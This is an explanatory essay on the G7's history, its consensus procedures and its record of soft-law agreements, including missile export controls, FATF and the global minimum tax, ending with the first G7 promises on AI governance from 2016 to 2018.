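# The G7 summit and the governance of artificial intelligence, from 1975 to 2026

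## What is the G7, and how does it reach an agreement?

The Group of Seven (G7) is an informal club of rich democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union takes part in every meeting, through the presidents of the European Council and the European Commission. The leaders first met in 1975, during a recession and an oil crisis, and have met every year since, though in 2020 only by video link. Their agenda has grown from currencies and energy to include wars, epidemics, climate change and digital technology. Since 2018 they have also made promises on artificial intelligence (AI). The best known is a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, which the members adopted in 2023, when Japan chaired the group.

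The G7 has no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025). It also has no charter or budget of its own, and the country in the chair pays for the year's work. The leaders do not vote. A government that breaks a G7 promise breaks no law, and no court or inspector enforces these promises.

Any power the G7 has comes from its members. Each leader runs a government that can pass laws, spend money and instruct its delegates in bodies that, unlike the G7, have charters, such as the International Monetary Fund. *What Does the G7 Do?*, a guide from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, puts the seven countries' combined output in 2025 at about $55 trillion, some 45 percent of the world economy. Policy Magazine's *Whither the Gs?* says that working by consensus and from common values has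 given the group influence over formal institutions and helped it start new ones, including the Financial Action Task Force against money laundering. But relying on consensus and common values also makes the G7 fragile. *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026), a commentary from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that the group can use its weight only if its members share core values, trust one another and bar no subject from discussion. It concludes that none of these conditions has held since President Donald Trump began his second term in January 2025.

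### From a library to a summit

The G7 grew out of private meetings between the finance ministers of the United States, Britain, France and West Germany. They first met in the White House library in the spring of 1973 and kept meeting, usually without papers or officials. They called themselves the Library Group, a name they chose because it was dull. Japan joined later. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *The G7 summits*, a history based on declassified British and American records, the French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, proposed in July 1975 that heads of government meet in the same way. Giscard chiefly wanted a return to fixed exchange rates. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, and the American president, Gerald Ford, also pushed for a meeting, but with a wider agenda.

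The leaders of France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States met at the château of Rambouillet, outside Paris, from 15 to 17 November 1975. Giscard had planned for five countries, but Italy pressed successfully to be included, while Canada tried and failed. The G7's *Declaration of Rambouillet* (1975) set out 15 points on growth, inflation, trade, currencies and energy. In the last point, the six undertook to cooperate "in the framework of existing institutions" and did not create a new one. According to the Thatcher Foundation's reading of the files, nobody at Rambouillet intended or expected the summit to become a yearly event, and Giscard and Schmidt were both far from keen on the idea.

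The summits became a series almost by accident, when Ford asked for a second meeting in an election year. Canada attended that meeting, in Puerto Rico in June 1976, and became the seventh member, because the Americans had agreed to go to Rambouillet only if it was included in future. The European Community, the EU's forerunner, was admitted at the London summit in May 1977 after months of quarrelling, with France the main opponent. Under the compromise, Roy Jenkins, the president of the European Commission, could attend, but not as a full or equal participant. Giscard stayed away from the opening dinner in protest. CFR dates the Community's full participation to 1981 and describes the EU today as a "nonenumerated" member, meaning that it has a seat but does not count towards the seven. The EU also never holds the presidency.

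Russia joined in 1998, which turned the group into the G8. President Bill Clinton hoped that membership would draw Boris Yeltsin's government towards the West and make it more willing to accept NATO's eastward expansion. Finance ministries had doubts about coordinating economic policy with a country that had a small economy and large debts. In 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, the other members suspended it and the G8 became the G7 again.

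By then the group had lost part of its original role. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India, Brazil and other large economies as well as the seven, met in Washington to deal with the crisis. *Historical Echoes*, a blog post from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, called the G20 the main forum for international economic questions (Farber, 2012). The G7 continued with a narrower purpose, as a place where allied democracies try to agree on a common position.

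### How a promise travels through a presidency

A G7 promise usually takes months to write, and most of the writing happens before the leaders arrive. The promise to make members less dependent on China for critical minerals, the metals used in magnets, batteries and chips, is a useful example because two presidencies in a row have worked on it.

Reaching an agreement starts with the presidency, which one of the seven countries holds for a calendar year: Italy in 2024, Canada in 2025, France in 2026, the United States in 2027. The presidency hosts the meetings, sets the priorities and decides which outsiders to invite. It also supplies the staff, so the "G7 Secretariat" that President Emmanuel Macron thanked at the end of the 2026 summit was a French team. In June 2025, Canada got the leaders to agree to a Critical Minerals Action Plan. France could have dropped the subject when it took over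 on 1 January 2026, but chose to keep it. The French Treasury's *France's G7 Presidency in 2026* lists secure supplies of minerals among the priorities for both finance and trade.

The work then goes into tracks, each a year-long series of meetings of ministers and officials on one field. France set up seven (foreign affairs, development, trade, finance, digital, environment and home affairs), with almost 60 working groups under them. The tracks change with the host. The Canadian Prime Minister's list of 2025 meetings, for example, also includes meetings of labour and industry ministers. In finance, the oldest track, ministers met online in January 2026, in Washington in April and in Paris in May, with two more meetings due after the summit. Their deputies held technical sessions in between. Minerals came up in the finance, trade and foreign affairs tracks at once, and in April France used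 the finance track to open talks on them with the multilateral development banks.

The sherpas sit above the tracks. A sherpa is a leader's personal representative, who negotiates the summit texts in advance, and is named after the mountain guides who get climbers to a summit. The role is as old as the meetings. Before Rambouillet, a few trusted emissaries met at the Carlton hotel in New York to prepare the conclusions, since the reasoning was that heads of government could not be seen to meet and produce nothing. Sherpas have met four or five times a year ever since, according to *G7/8 Official-Level Meetings and Documents*, by the G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that archives and studies the group's texts. In France the sherpa is the president's diplomatic adviser, with a deputy, the sous-sherpa, at the foreign ministry. France also invited the guest countries of 2026 to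 send people to sherpa meetings, so that they had some part in preparing texts they might later endorse.

Peter Boehm, a Canadian senator who was his country's sherpa in 2018, described the order of work that year in Policy Magazine's *Policy Q&A*. The sherpas first negotiated seven statements on single issues and finished them *ad referendum*, meaning subject to the leaders' approval. They kept the general communiqué for last. Before the leaders met, the sherpas had planned to turn it into a statement by the chair if consensus on it failed.

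Leaders then adopt the text by consensus, meaning that none of them objects. A single leader can block a sentence that the other six want. The six can then soften the sentence, drop the subject, or let the disagreement show, and much of the sherpas' work is finding out early which of these it will be. At the June 2026 summit in Evian, France, no leader blocked the declaration on minerals, and it was the longest of the summit's texts.

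What happens after a summit depends on how specific the leaders' commitments are. Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, counted 172 commitments in the Evian texts. He defines a commitment as a public, collective, precise and "politically binding" pledge about future action. Eight had a precise deadline, so the other 164 had no set date by which anyone could call the promise broken. The leaders assigned seven to G7 ministers and four to the G20. Kirton rates the summit's performance as strong, and his criticisms do not include the lack of deadlines. Ministers continue the work after the summit, and Macron (2026) said at the closing press conference that they would meet to finish certain points before the French presidency ended at the close of the year, with a meeting on AI planned for September.

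Work that needs experts for longer than a year has to go to an organisation that employs them. For AI this is mostly the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris to which all seven countries belong. Since February 2025 it has run the questionnaire in which companies report publicly on how they apply the 2023 code of conduct. It also hosts the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, which France and Canada launched. Its staff give the G7 some continuity because they stay in place while the presidency moves from one country to the next. The OECD can design the questionnaire, collect the replies and publish them, but it has no more power than the G7 to make a company answer.

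The code is an example of soft law, meaning written rules that are intended to guide conduct but are not legally binding. Soft law works through reputation, or because a legislature or a large customer later puts the same requirements into a binding law or contract. The G7 has few other tools, and its soft law on AI has to cover a technology that keeps changing. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time, so newer models keep displacing older ones from the category. The most capable models of spring 2023, when the G7 began its work on advanced AI, stopped qualifying long ago, but the leaders have only one summit a year at which to revise their agreements.

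The G7 presidency passes to another country at the end of December, and the new host can continue work on earlier promises or drop it. No G7 body exists that could object if it does. Italy, Canada and France took up migrant smuggling in three successive years. The Kananaskis Wildfire Charter of 2025, which several guest countries also endorsed, had no successor. By Kirton's count, the texts from the Evian summit the following June contained no commitment on wildfires, climate change or the natural environment. AI was a leading subject of the leaders' promises in 2025, but few of those they made at Evian were about it. The United States, as host in 2027, will decide whether the minerals work continues that year.

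### What the different texts show

G7 governments publish several kinds of document, and the differences between them are a fair guide to how far the members really agree.

The classic form of G7 agreement is the communiqué, a single negotiated text that all the leaders adopt and that covers most of the agenda. According to *The Documentation of the G7/G8 System*, summits issued one such declaration on economic matters from the beginning, while their political texts were much less regular. A communiqué is hard to agree on. Because it covers so many subjects, a member may accept a paragraph on trade that it dislikes in order to keep one on Ukraine, but a member that cannot accept a paragraph puts the whole document at risk. In 2017, when Trump refused to commit the United States to the Paris Agreement on climate, the other leaders set out the American position separately in the communiqué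 so that everyone could sign it, and all of them did.

A year later, at Charlevoix in Quebec, that kind of arrangement failed. The leaders had endorsed a communiqué, but Trump, already on the plane home, announced on Twitter that he had told his officials not to endorse it. *G7 summit in Canada won’t release a joint statement*, an Associated Press report (Boak and Gillies, 2025), quotes Boehm's recollection that the big dispute had been over references to the "rules-based international order". The episode showed that at any later summit a leader could undo months of sherpas' work with one message, and that a communiqué was the kind of document most vulnerable to this.

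A stand-alone leaders' statement covers one subject but has the same standing as a communiqué, because every leader adopts it. Members may agree on that subject just as firmly. Issuing separate statements hides disagreement on other subjects, because a topic that divides the members gets no statement. It also lets guests sign a text they support without endorsing the others.

Ministers issue their own declarations at the end of their track meetings. These tend to get less attention than leaders' statements and do not commit a head of government who disagrees, but they may be a better record of what the governments think. In 2026, an interviewer for another of Policy Magazine's *Policy Q&A* features asked Boehm whether ministers' communiqués had become a more accurate picture of the group than the summits, given how much attention there was on Trump. Boehm said he believed so.

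The weakest form is the chair's statement or chair's summary, which the presidency issues in its own name. Hosts have sometimes cleared such a text with the other members first, so its weight varies. At Kananaskis in June 2025, the members failed to agree on a joint statement about Ukraine. According to Global News' *G7 leaders agree on AI adoption, critical minerals, but not Ukraine* (2025), a Canadian official told reporters that the United States had wanted weaker language than the others, and that Canada would put the stronger language into its chair's statement, which "does not require consensus". The G7's chair's summary (2025) says that "G7 Leaders" were resolute in exploring all options to put maximum pressure on Russia, including financial sanctions. This is Canada's account of the discussion, though a reader who did not know the history would take it for a promise by all seven members.

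### Why the long communiqué disappeared

At the 2024 summit in Apulia, Italy, the leaders issued one document of almost 20,000 words. They have not issued a general communiqué since. The table uses Kirton's counts, except for the 2024 and 2025 commitments, which come from *G7 compliance from Kananaskis to Évian amid shifting priorities* by his G7 Research Group colleagues Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026).

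| Summit | What the leaders issued | Words | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apulia, 2024 | One communiqué | 19,795 | 469 |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Separate statements and a chair's summary | 6,140 | 150 |
| Evian, 2026 | Nine separate statements, no chair's summary | 9,161 | 172 |

Commitments have fallen sharply since 2024, but that year's total was well above average. The 51 summits before Evian 2026 averaged 154 commitments, so Kananaskis 2025 was about normal and Evian somewhat above. Hosts have also summed up the discussion in place of a negotiated communiqué before. Koch (2017), in *Have the G7 or G8 Leaders Ever Agreed Not to Issue a Communiqué?*, lists five summits in a row where this happened, from 2002 to 2006, the first two of which were also at Kananaskis and Evian. A missing communiqué does not prove that the leaders quarreled, so one has to look at why the hosts left it out.

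In 2025 the G7 members did not seek a joint communiqué because they did not think they could agree on one. Days before the Kananaskis summit, The Japan Times (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the talks, that the members would not attempt one because the United States disagreed so widely with the rest on Ukraine, climate change and other matters, and that the Canadian hosts preferred separate statements. Boehm also told Policy Magazine's *Policy Q&A* before the summit that neither negotiators nor leaders could achieve a lengthy consensus text. Prime Minister Mark Carney instead asked for short statements on specific outcomes. This approach partly worked. Trump left a day early, but The Logic reported that the United States had endorsed every joint statement and that negotiators had settled many of the details beforehand.

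France adopted the method and refined it. Three weeks before Evian, a source in the negotiations told the Japanese news agency Jiji Press that nobody was working on a comprehensive declaration. According to the agency's article *G7 Seen Skipping Joint Communique at June Summit*, the aim was to avoid exposing disagreements between the United States and the European members. Chatham House reports that France also left off the agenda any subject on which the United States would not engage or on which its position was likely to be unacceptable to the other six, including climate change, the future of the trading system and the broad governance of digital technology. Splitting the outcome into nine texts also let the five guest countries choose which to back. All five backed the text on children's safety online, and support for the others varied.

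Macron could therefore truthfully announce nine statements, "all unanimous", but the hosts had arranged that unanimity by choosing the questions. One sign of what was lost is Kirton's count of how often the leaders affirmed democracy and human rights, the values the group calls its foundation. They did so four times at Evian, compared with 20 at Kananaskis the year before and an average of 33 at earlier summits. Shorter texts explain some of that fall but hardly all of it, since Evian's texts were 50% longer than those from Kananaskis.

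Chatham House suggests that France could instead have published further declarations from the other six members and their partners, outside the G7's name, without asking the United States to sign. Macron decided against leaving the Americans out. According to *No final communique issued at Evian G7 summit* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, he acknowledged the differences over climate change and the United Nations, but said he preferred to be "pragmatic" and keep engaging with Washington so that the G7 would not become a "6+1".

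## What has the G7 changed in Western policy?

G7 promises are not legally binding, so any effect they have must show up in something that is, such as a budget, an export licence or a tax law. Even then the summit may deserve little of the credit, because leaders often promise what their governments had already decided to do. Judging a summit's effect therefore means comparing what governments did afterwards with what they would probably have done without it. Four agreements, on economic stimulus and oil, missile exports, money laundering and corporate tax, left enough evidence to attempt this. They show how a promise without legal force can change policy, but they are a poor guide to how often that happens, because they are among the G7's best-known results. The G7 Research Group's compliance scores, which rate as a percentage how far members act on a promise, measure that more directly.

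### Bonn, 1978: German stimulus for American oil prices

In the mid-1970s the rich economies were recovering slowly from the first oil shock. The United States, with the support of the weaker economies and the OECD, wanted West Germany and Japan to stimulate demand so that their growth would pull the others along. The Germans and the Japanese protested that careful economic managers should not have to rescue spendthrifts. Chancellor Schmidt also complained that the Americans were importing ever more oil and seemed unconcerned about the falling dollar. Price controls kept American oil below the world price, and President Jimmy Carter's energy programme was stuck in Congress.

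At the Bonn summit on 16 and 17 July 1978, the leaders traded policy commitments. In the summit declaration (G7, 1978), the German delegation promised to propose measures worth up to one percent of gross national product to its legislature by the end of August. James Callaghan, the British prime minister, put one percent at about 13 billion marks in a statement republished by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. The United States promised to raise its oil prices to the world level by the end of 1980. Japan's prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, restated a growth target about 1.5 percentage points above the previous year's result and agreed to decide by September whether meeting it required further measures.

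This promise was more exact than those the leaders had made the year before, and a chancellor could keep it by sending a bill to parliament by a given date. In London in May 1977, Schmidt had assured the others that the German economy would grow by 5 percent that year, which no chancellor can guarantee. It grew by 2.4 percent, according to Time's *West Germans fear inflation more than U.S. displeasure*.

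The leaders settled the German figure in person, according to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Bonn Economic Summit Meeting*. President Giscard asked Schmidt for something more specific, perhaps half a percent to one percent. Schmidt, who was supposedly under foreign pressure, put up very little resistance. He replied that he was willing, but that Carter's own delegation had turned such a figure down. Carter then agreed to "up to 1%".

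The American political scientist Robert Putnam explained why in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). Officials in Schmidt's office and the economics ministry, along with the Social Democrats and the trade unions, had argued privately since early 1978 that Germany needed a stimulus for its own good. The finance ministry, the Free Democrats in the governing coalition, the banks and above all the central bank's leaders opposed it. Schmidt privately agreed with those who wanted a stimulus, but he pretended to be reluctant to the end and "let himself be pushed".

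Much the same happened in the other two capitals. In Tokyo, the trade ministry, business interests and some governing-party politicians used American demands as an argument against the finance ministry. In Washington, economic officials favoured a tougher energy policy, but Carter's closest political aides did not. American negotiators occasionally invited their foreign counterparts to press the United States harder. In his closing remarks, available online from the document archive The American Presidency Project, Carter presented the energy commitment as made partly "at the request of others".

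Putnam calls this a two-level game. A leader bargains with other governments at one table and with legislators, ministries, parties and interest groups at another, and needs a deal acceptable at both. He defines a leader's "win-set" as all the international agreements that would gain enough domestic support in a yes-or-no choice. Approval need not involve a parliamentary vote, since a ministry or a trade union can also block an agreement by refusing to carry out its part. Governments can agree only where all their win-sets overlap, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. But a small win-set helps a negotiator bargain, because a leader who can credibly say that parliament would reject a concession may not have to make it.

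The theory also separates voluntary defection, in which a government could keep its promise but chooses not to, from involuntary defection, in which a leader tries to keep it but cannot get the approval needed at home. The negotiators at Bonn worried mainly about involuntary defection, especially about whether Carter could deliver anything on energy.

Germany and Japan enacted their measures more than six months before Carter decided, in April 1979, to lift the oil price controls in stages. Nothing in the deal protected them if he failed to follow, and he could have dropped the pledge once the United States had what it wanted from them. Opponents in Congress had blocked decontrol under Presidents Nixon and Ford as well, so Carter did it by administrative means. His schedule would bring American prices to the world level by October 1981, about nine months later than promised and safely after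 the 1980 election. According to Putnam, supporters and opponents of decontrol agree that the pledge was central to the administration's argument that winter and instrumental in the decision.

Putnam therefore thinks the summit caused the changes, but only because a faction in each capital already wanted the policy and was losing. In Tokyo, a finance ministry official attributed 70 percent of the outcome to foreign pressure, while a trade ministry official attributed half. Putnam concedes that it is hard to know what would have happened without the summit. He also describes Bonn as the clearest case up to then of a summit that left everyone happier, so one should not expect the same of an ordinary year.

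Some scholars doubt the theory itself. *The 1968 Paris peace negotiations* (2010) uses new archival research on that year's Vietnam talks to challenge it, though such evidence is more relevant to how widely the theory applies than to what happened at Bonn. People also disagree about whether the policy was wise. After a second oil shock and higher inflation, many people came to see the bargain as a mistake, and in 1986 German policymakers cited it as a reason not to trade more stimulus for cuts in the American budget deficit.

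### The missile regime of 1987

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement to restrict exports of rockets and the parts and know-how to make them, has a much weaker connection to any summit. It began with the United States, which had worried about missile programmes in developing countries since the 1970s. In November 1982 President Ronald Reagan signed a directive to look for ways to control them. American officials opened talks with Britain and soon brought in France, West Germany, Italy, Canada and Japan. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga, 1994) cites the Canadian government's explanation that these countries took part because they were major suppliers of the technology.

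The seven governments first met together in June 1983, reached a consensus in March 1985, and then began to apply the rules without announcing them. France held up the announcement by demanding American concessions over the Treaty of Rarotonga, which set up a nuclear-free zone in the South Pacific, where France was testing nuclear weapons. The governments exchanged diplomatic notes and published the rules on 16 April 1987. Even then, France, Italy and West Germany did not formally state that they were taking part.

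Ozga's chronology of the negotiations over the Missile Technology Control Regime includes no G7 summit. The regime's restrictions were "virtually identical" to those the United States already had, so the Americans in effect persuaded their main competitors to adopt American rules. Speier, a former Pentagon official, gives a first-hand account in *The Missile Technology Control Regime* (1995). In its foreword, Vann Van Diepen, who later led American work on the regime, credits "bottom up" policymaking by working-level experts, supported by officials just below cabinet rank. It helped that the G7 governments were used to dealing with one another and made much of the equipment in question, but this does not show that a promise by leaders changed what their governments did.

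The MTCR consists of guidelines and an annex, a common list of items that every member agrees to license. According to the regime's website, the stricter of its two categories covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, along with their main subsystems. The 500-kilogram threshold reflects the expectation that a country's first nuclear warheads would be heavy and crude. Members start with a strong presumption against exporting anything in this category, and they may never export factories for making these items. The other category covers components and technologies that mostly have civilian uses too, which members may sell after checking the buyer and the purpose.

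The regime has no secretariat or inspectors and does not legally bind governments. Its members make every decision by consensus, and France circulates the documents. A member that wants to sell something another member has refused to sell must consult that member first, so that a buyer refused by one country cannot simply turn to another. Members enforce the rules only through their national laws. An Italian company that ships a listed part without a licence breaks Italian law, but Italy does not breach a treaty.

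In autumn 1987, American and British officials accused a division of the Italian company SNIA-BPD of supplying technology for the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing. The United States blocked sales of American technology to the company until April 1988, after Italy had dealt with its concerns. In July 1989, Italian authorities charged nine former employees with illegal exports. Argentina later dismantled the project. Ozga lists this among the results that observers credit to the regime, along with the cancellation of two Brazilian missile systems and delays to India's programme. In the regime's first 29 months, the United States refused 29 export licences under the rules and the other members reported 13 refusals.

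Critics at the time thought the agreement was weak, and Senator John McCain called it "nearly toothless". In 1989 France planned to sell Brazil rocket motor technology for its space programme and said the guidelines allowed it, while the United States protested that they did not. Congress passed a law in 1990 to sanction sellers outside the regime that supplied listed items to buyers also outside it, and the United States had used the law six times by early 1994. During the debate, Senator Richard Lugar had warned that members would stop sharing information about their own companies if doing so could lead to American sanctions. Ozga judges that the regime slows the spread of missile technology but cannot by itself stop a determined country.

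The regime has grown from seven members to 35. India, once a prominent critic that called it discriminatory, joined in 2016. Several other countries follow its guidelines without being members. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear and other weapons risks, counts China among the governments that have agreed to apply them, although the members have not accepted China's application to join.

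### Money laundering: a task force that outgrew its mandate

At the Paris summit of July 1989, the leaders gave priority to the environment for the first time, and the subject took up 10 of the communiqué's 22 pages, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Summit Stresses Ecological Threat*. In paragraph 53, at the end of a list of measures against the drug trade, the leaders also agreed to convene a "financial action task force" with other interested countries. France would call the first meeting, and the task force would assess existing cooperation against money laundering, consider further measures and report by April 1990. The communiqué, archived by The American Presidency Project, contains no plan for a permanent organisation and no penalties.

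The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) began with 16 members: the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries. Its anniversary history, *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), describes how it developed. Within a year the members had agreed 40 Recommendations, which set out the laws, supervision and police powers governments needed to detect and punish money laundering. In 1991 FATF began to monitor whether its members were applying them. This grew into mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries examine a government's laws and practice and publish a report with ratings. In 2000 FATF started naming jurisdictions with serious weaknesses.

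The founders had not planned to go that far. *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) points out that early members could not agree on a "white list" of countries with good systems. They issued their first warnings to two fellow members, Austria and Turkey. In 2000, FATF turned to non-members and listed 16 jurisdictions within four months. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank strongly criticised the process, and FATF suspended it once every jurisdiction had come off the list. Members redesigned the system in 2007 and again in 2010. It now has a "grey list" of countries that have agreed to fix their problems under supervision and a "black list" of countries that have not cooperated. FATF was, in theory, a temporary body until ministers gave it an open-ended mandate in April 2019.

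By February 2019 FATF had reviewed 81 countries and publicly named 69, of which 44 had made the required reforms and left the process. Its standards now reach 205 jurisdictions through a network of regional bodies. These are FATF's own figures, and they measure laws and procedures better than they measure crime. FATF also acknowledges in its own history that no country had yet shown a high level of effectiveness in stopping people from hiding assets behind companies and trusts, and that 44 percent of those assessed rated low.

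Scholars disagree about why governments change their laws when FATF, which has no authority over them, puts them on a list. Julia Morse, in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), argues that markets enforce the list. Banks and investors treat it as information about risk and may restrict lending to the countries on it. According to UCLA's summary of her later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, banks in the listed country then lobby their own government for new laws.

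Morse found that banks' foreign liabilities fell when a country was on FATF's list, but Case-Ruchala and Nance reran the statistical test and did not find the effect. Although Morse had data on 47 countries listed between 2010 and 2015, the analysis dropped any observation with a missing control variable, which left only 10 of them. When Case-Ruchala and Nance removed the controls and brought back all 47 countries, the relationship was no longer distinguishable from zero. They also found no effect on foreign portfolio investment. Without controls, however, their test can show only whether listing and money flows move together.

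Later studies have found that capital inflows fall after a country goes on the grey list. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an IMF working paper, used machine learning and found a large fall. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, used more frequent data and looked for a break on the date FATF published its decision. They estimate that grey-listing reduces inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of a country's quarterly output, and that only 40 to 70 percent of the loss is recovered after the country leaves the list. The effect is concentrated in emerging and developing economies and in countries that are more open to trade and foreign capital.

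The evidence now suggests that a bad FATF report does real financial harm, but more to some countries than to others. Rich members of FATF have much less to fear from one than a small economy that depends on a few foreign banks. Listing may also put pressure on a country even if no money leaves, as long as its officials and bankers believe that money will leave. Case-Ruchala and Nance cite research in which the fear of financial losses leads domestic groups to push for reform. They also review an older argument about how much the United States mattered. Daniel Drezner credits American and European coercion for the worldwide standard, while Beth Simmons thinks that the United States was unwilling to pay for enforcement and relied on embarrassing other governments.

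The leaders at the 1989 summit created FATF and set its first deadline. But they asked for a report on drug money, and officials took another eleven years to produce the public list that gave the Recommendations their force.

### The minimum tax and sanctions on Russia

The global minimum tax shows that a G7 agreement can depend on the American position. Large companies can often book their profits in countries that hardly tax them, and governments have cut their rates to attract those profits. Negotiators from about 140 countries had been discussing a minimum rate at the OECD for two years when President Joe Biden's administration backed one in spring 2021. On 5 June, G7 finance ministers in London committed to a rate of at least 15 percent, and the leaders endorsed it at their summit in Cornwall the following week. By October, 136 countries and jurisdictions had agreed to 15 percent.

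The rules cover company groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. Suppose a subsidiary makes a taxable profit of €100 million in a country where it pays only 5 percent. That country can collect the missing 10 points, or €10 million, through a top-up tax. If it does not, the country where the parent company is based can collect the money. If that country does not either, other countries where the group operates can. A government outside the agreement therefore gains little by keeping its tax low, because another government collects the difference.

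The European Union put the rules into a directive in December 2022, and Britain, Japan and Canada passed laws of their own. Biden wanted to bring American law into line but could not get the changes through Congress, which in Putnam's terms was involuntary defection. President Donald Trump defected voluntarily, declaring on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, that the agreement had no force in the United States unless Congress enacted it. Republicans in the House of Representatives then added a retaliatory tax, known as Section 899, to a budget bill. It would have fallen on companies and investors from countries that used the rules against American groups.

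On 28 June 2025 the G7, chaired by Canada, announced an understanding that groups with an American parent company would be exempt from the top-up taxes that other countries can charge on profits made elsewhere, on the grounds that the United States already had its own minimum taxes. In return, Section 899 was removed from the bill. On 5 January 2026 the wider OECD-led group, by then 147 countries and jurisdictions, agreed to an exemption for financial years beginning in 2026. A low-tax country can still charge its own top-up tax on an American subsidiary within its borders, but it has less reason to do so because no other country will collect the money if it does not.

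In 2021 the G7 mainly recorded a change that had already taken place in Washington, although it also supplied the 15 percent rate on which the larger negotiation settled. It had more influence of its own in 2025, when its seven governments struck a bargain that some 140 others accepted about six months later. That result was arguably due to the US threat of Section 899, which the other six members wanted to remove. The bargain probably saved the rest of the minimum tax system from a tax war, and its exception for US companies is the clearest sign of the G7's power over the tax.

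Sanctions on Russia also combine joint announcements with separate national laws. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the G7 governments and their partners froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, most of it in the European Union. At the 2024 Apulia summit, the leaders agreed to lend Ukraine about $50 billion and repay the loans from the profits on the frozen assets. The summit made a difference because the Europeans had planned to pass on the profits as they came in, while the Americans pushed for a large sum at the start. The United States paid out its $20 billion share in December 2024, a few weeks before Trump took office. The members had also capped the price of Russian oil at $60 a barrel in December 2022 by forbidding their shippers and insurers to handle oil that sold for more. When the European Union and Britain lowered the cap to $47.60 in 2025,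 the Trump administration did not follow.

### When does a G7 promise harden?

A promise hardens when ignoring it starts to cost a government or a company something. The four main cases got there by different routes.

| Agreement | Standing body | National law or action | Cost for outsiders | American support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonn package, 1978 | None | German and Japanese stimulus, American oil decontrol | None | Yes, with a delay |
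| Missile regime, 1987 | None | Export licensing in every member | Refused exports, and American sanctions from 1990 | Led the effort |
| FATF, 1989 | Yes, with peer review | Laws against money laundering | Public listing and harder access to foreign banks | Yes |
| Minimum tax, 2021 | The OECD | Laws in the EU, Britain, Japan and Canada | Other countries collect the tax, except from American groups | Withdrawn in 2025 |

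National action is the only condition that every case met, at least in part. Bonn needed neither a permanent body nor pressure on outsiders, because it asked a few governments to do one or two things each and then it was over. AI is a harder case, since the technology keeps changing and companies or countries outside the agreement can develop it too. Four conditions follow from the older cases, and an observer can check each of them against an AI promise without having to guess at leaders' sincerity:

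- A standing body assesses named companies or governments against a written standard and publishes the bad results as well as the good ones. FATF does this. An organisation that only publishes what participants choose to report about themselves does not.
- Members have put the substance of the promise into their own law, so that a developer that ignores it risks a fine, a refused licence or the loss of a contract. A speech or a national strategy that repeats the promise does not count.
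- Developers and countries that stay outside lose something they want, such as customers, finance, computer chips or access to a market. The loss has to come from the agreement and not from some unrelated dispute.
- The American government supports the promise and continues to do so after a change of president. This matters even more for AI than for tax, because American companies develop most of the leading models.

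A fair check must also allow for time. The missile rules took more than four years to negotiate, and FATF published its first list of non-members eleven years after the Paris summit. But FATF had a detailed standard within one year and was monitoring its own members within two, so signs of hardening can appear early even in a slow case.

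## How did the leaders' promises on AI change between 2016 and 2025?

The G7 leaders made their first promises on AI in 2018, mostly about possible harms such as lost privacy, biased systems and workers with outdated skills. In 2023 and 2024 they also addressed the risks of the most advanced systems. At the 2025 summit they largely left those risks out and focused mostly on getting small companies and government offices to use more AI.

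### Japan's proposal

G7 ministers discussed AI two years before the leaders made any promises about it. In April 2016, the information and communications technology ministers met in Takamatsu, Japan. Sanae Takaichi, then Japan's communications minister, proposed international basic rules for developing AI and offered eight principles as a starting point. These included human control of AI networks and respect for human dignity and privacy, The Japan Times (2016) reported. Takaichi said the other ministers generally supported further discussion, but they did not adopt the principles. The Japanese ministry's list of the meeting's papers, *Follow up items about documents of the 2016 G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting*, includes the proposal only as "distributed material".

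Japan wanted soft law from the start. *Towards AI Network Society* (Tsuchiya, 2018), a presentation from the same ministry, describes the aim as a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework". By July 2017 the ministry's expert group had drafted guidelines for developers with nine principles, among them safety, security, transparency and "controllability". Their demands were mild: developers should "pay attention to" whether people could control their systems, and governments should avoid burdening developers excessively.

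When G7 ministers met in Turin that September, they endorsed a vision of "human-centric" AI that would drive innovation and growth. They mentioned the Japanese work as one of several useful exchanges of views and called for more discussion. A month later, Japan's ministry and the OECD held a conference in Paris on AI policy.

*A new institution for governing AI* (2024), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, calls the G7 ministers' meetings of 2016 and 2017 the catalyst for the OECD's AI Principles, which 44 countries adopted in 2019. The G20 then based its own principles on them. If the commentary is right, the ministers' inconclusive talks had more effect than most of the leaders' later promises. But the OECD deserves part of the credit, since it had staff working on AI policy from 2016 who could continue their work between G7 meetings.

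### Charlevoix: the first promises by leaders

Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018 and put AI on the leaders' agenda. The G7 innovation ministers met in Montréal that March, during the scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' personal data, and several governments raised the subject there, according to *G7 nations agree on a 'common vision' for AI* (2018). In June the leaders adopted the twelve-point *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

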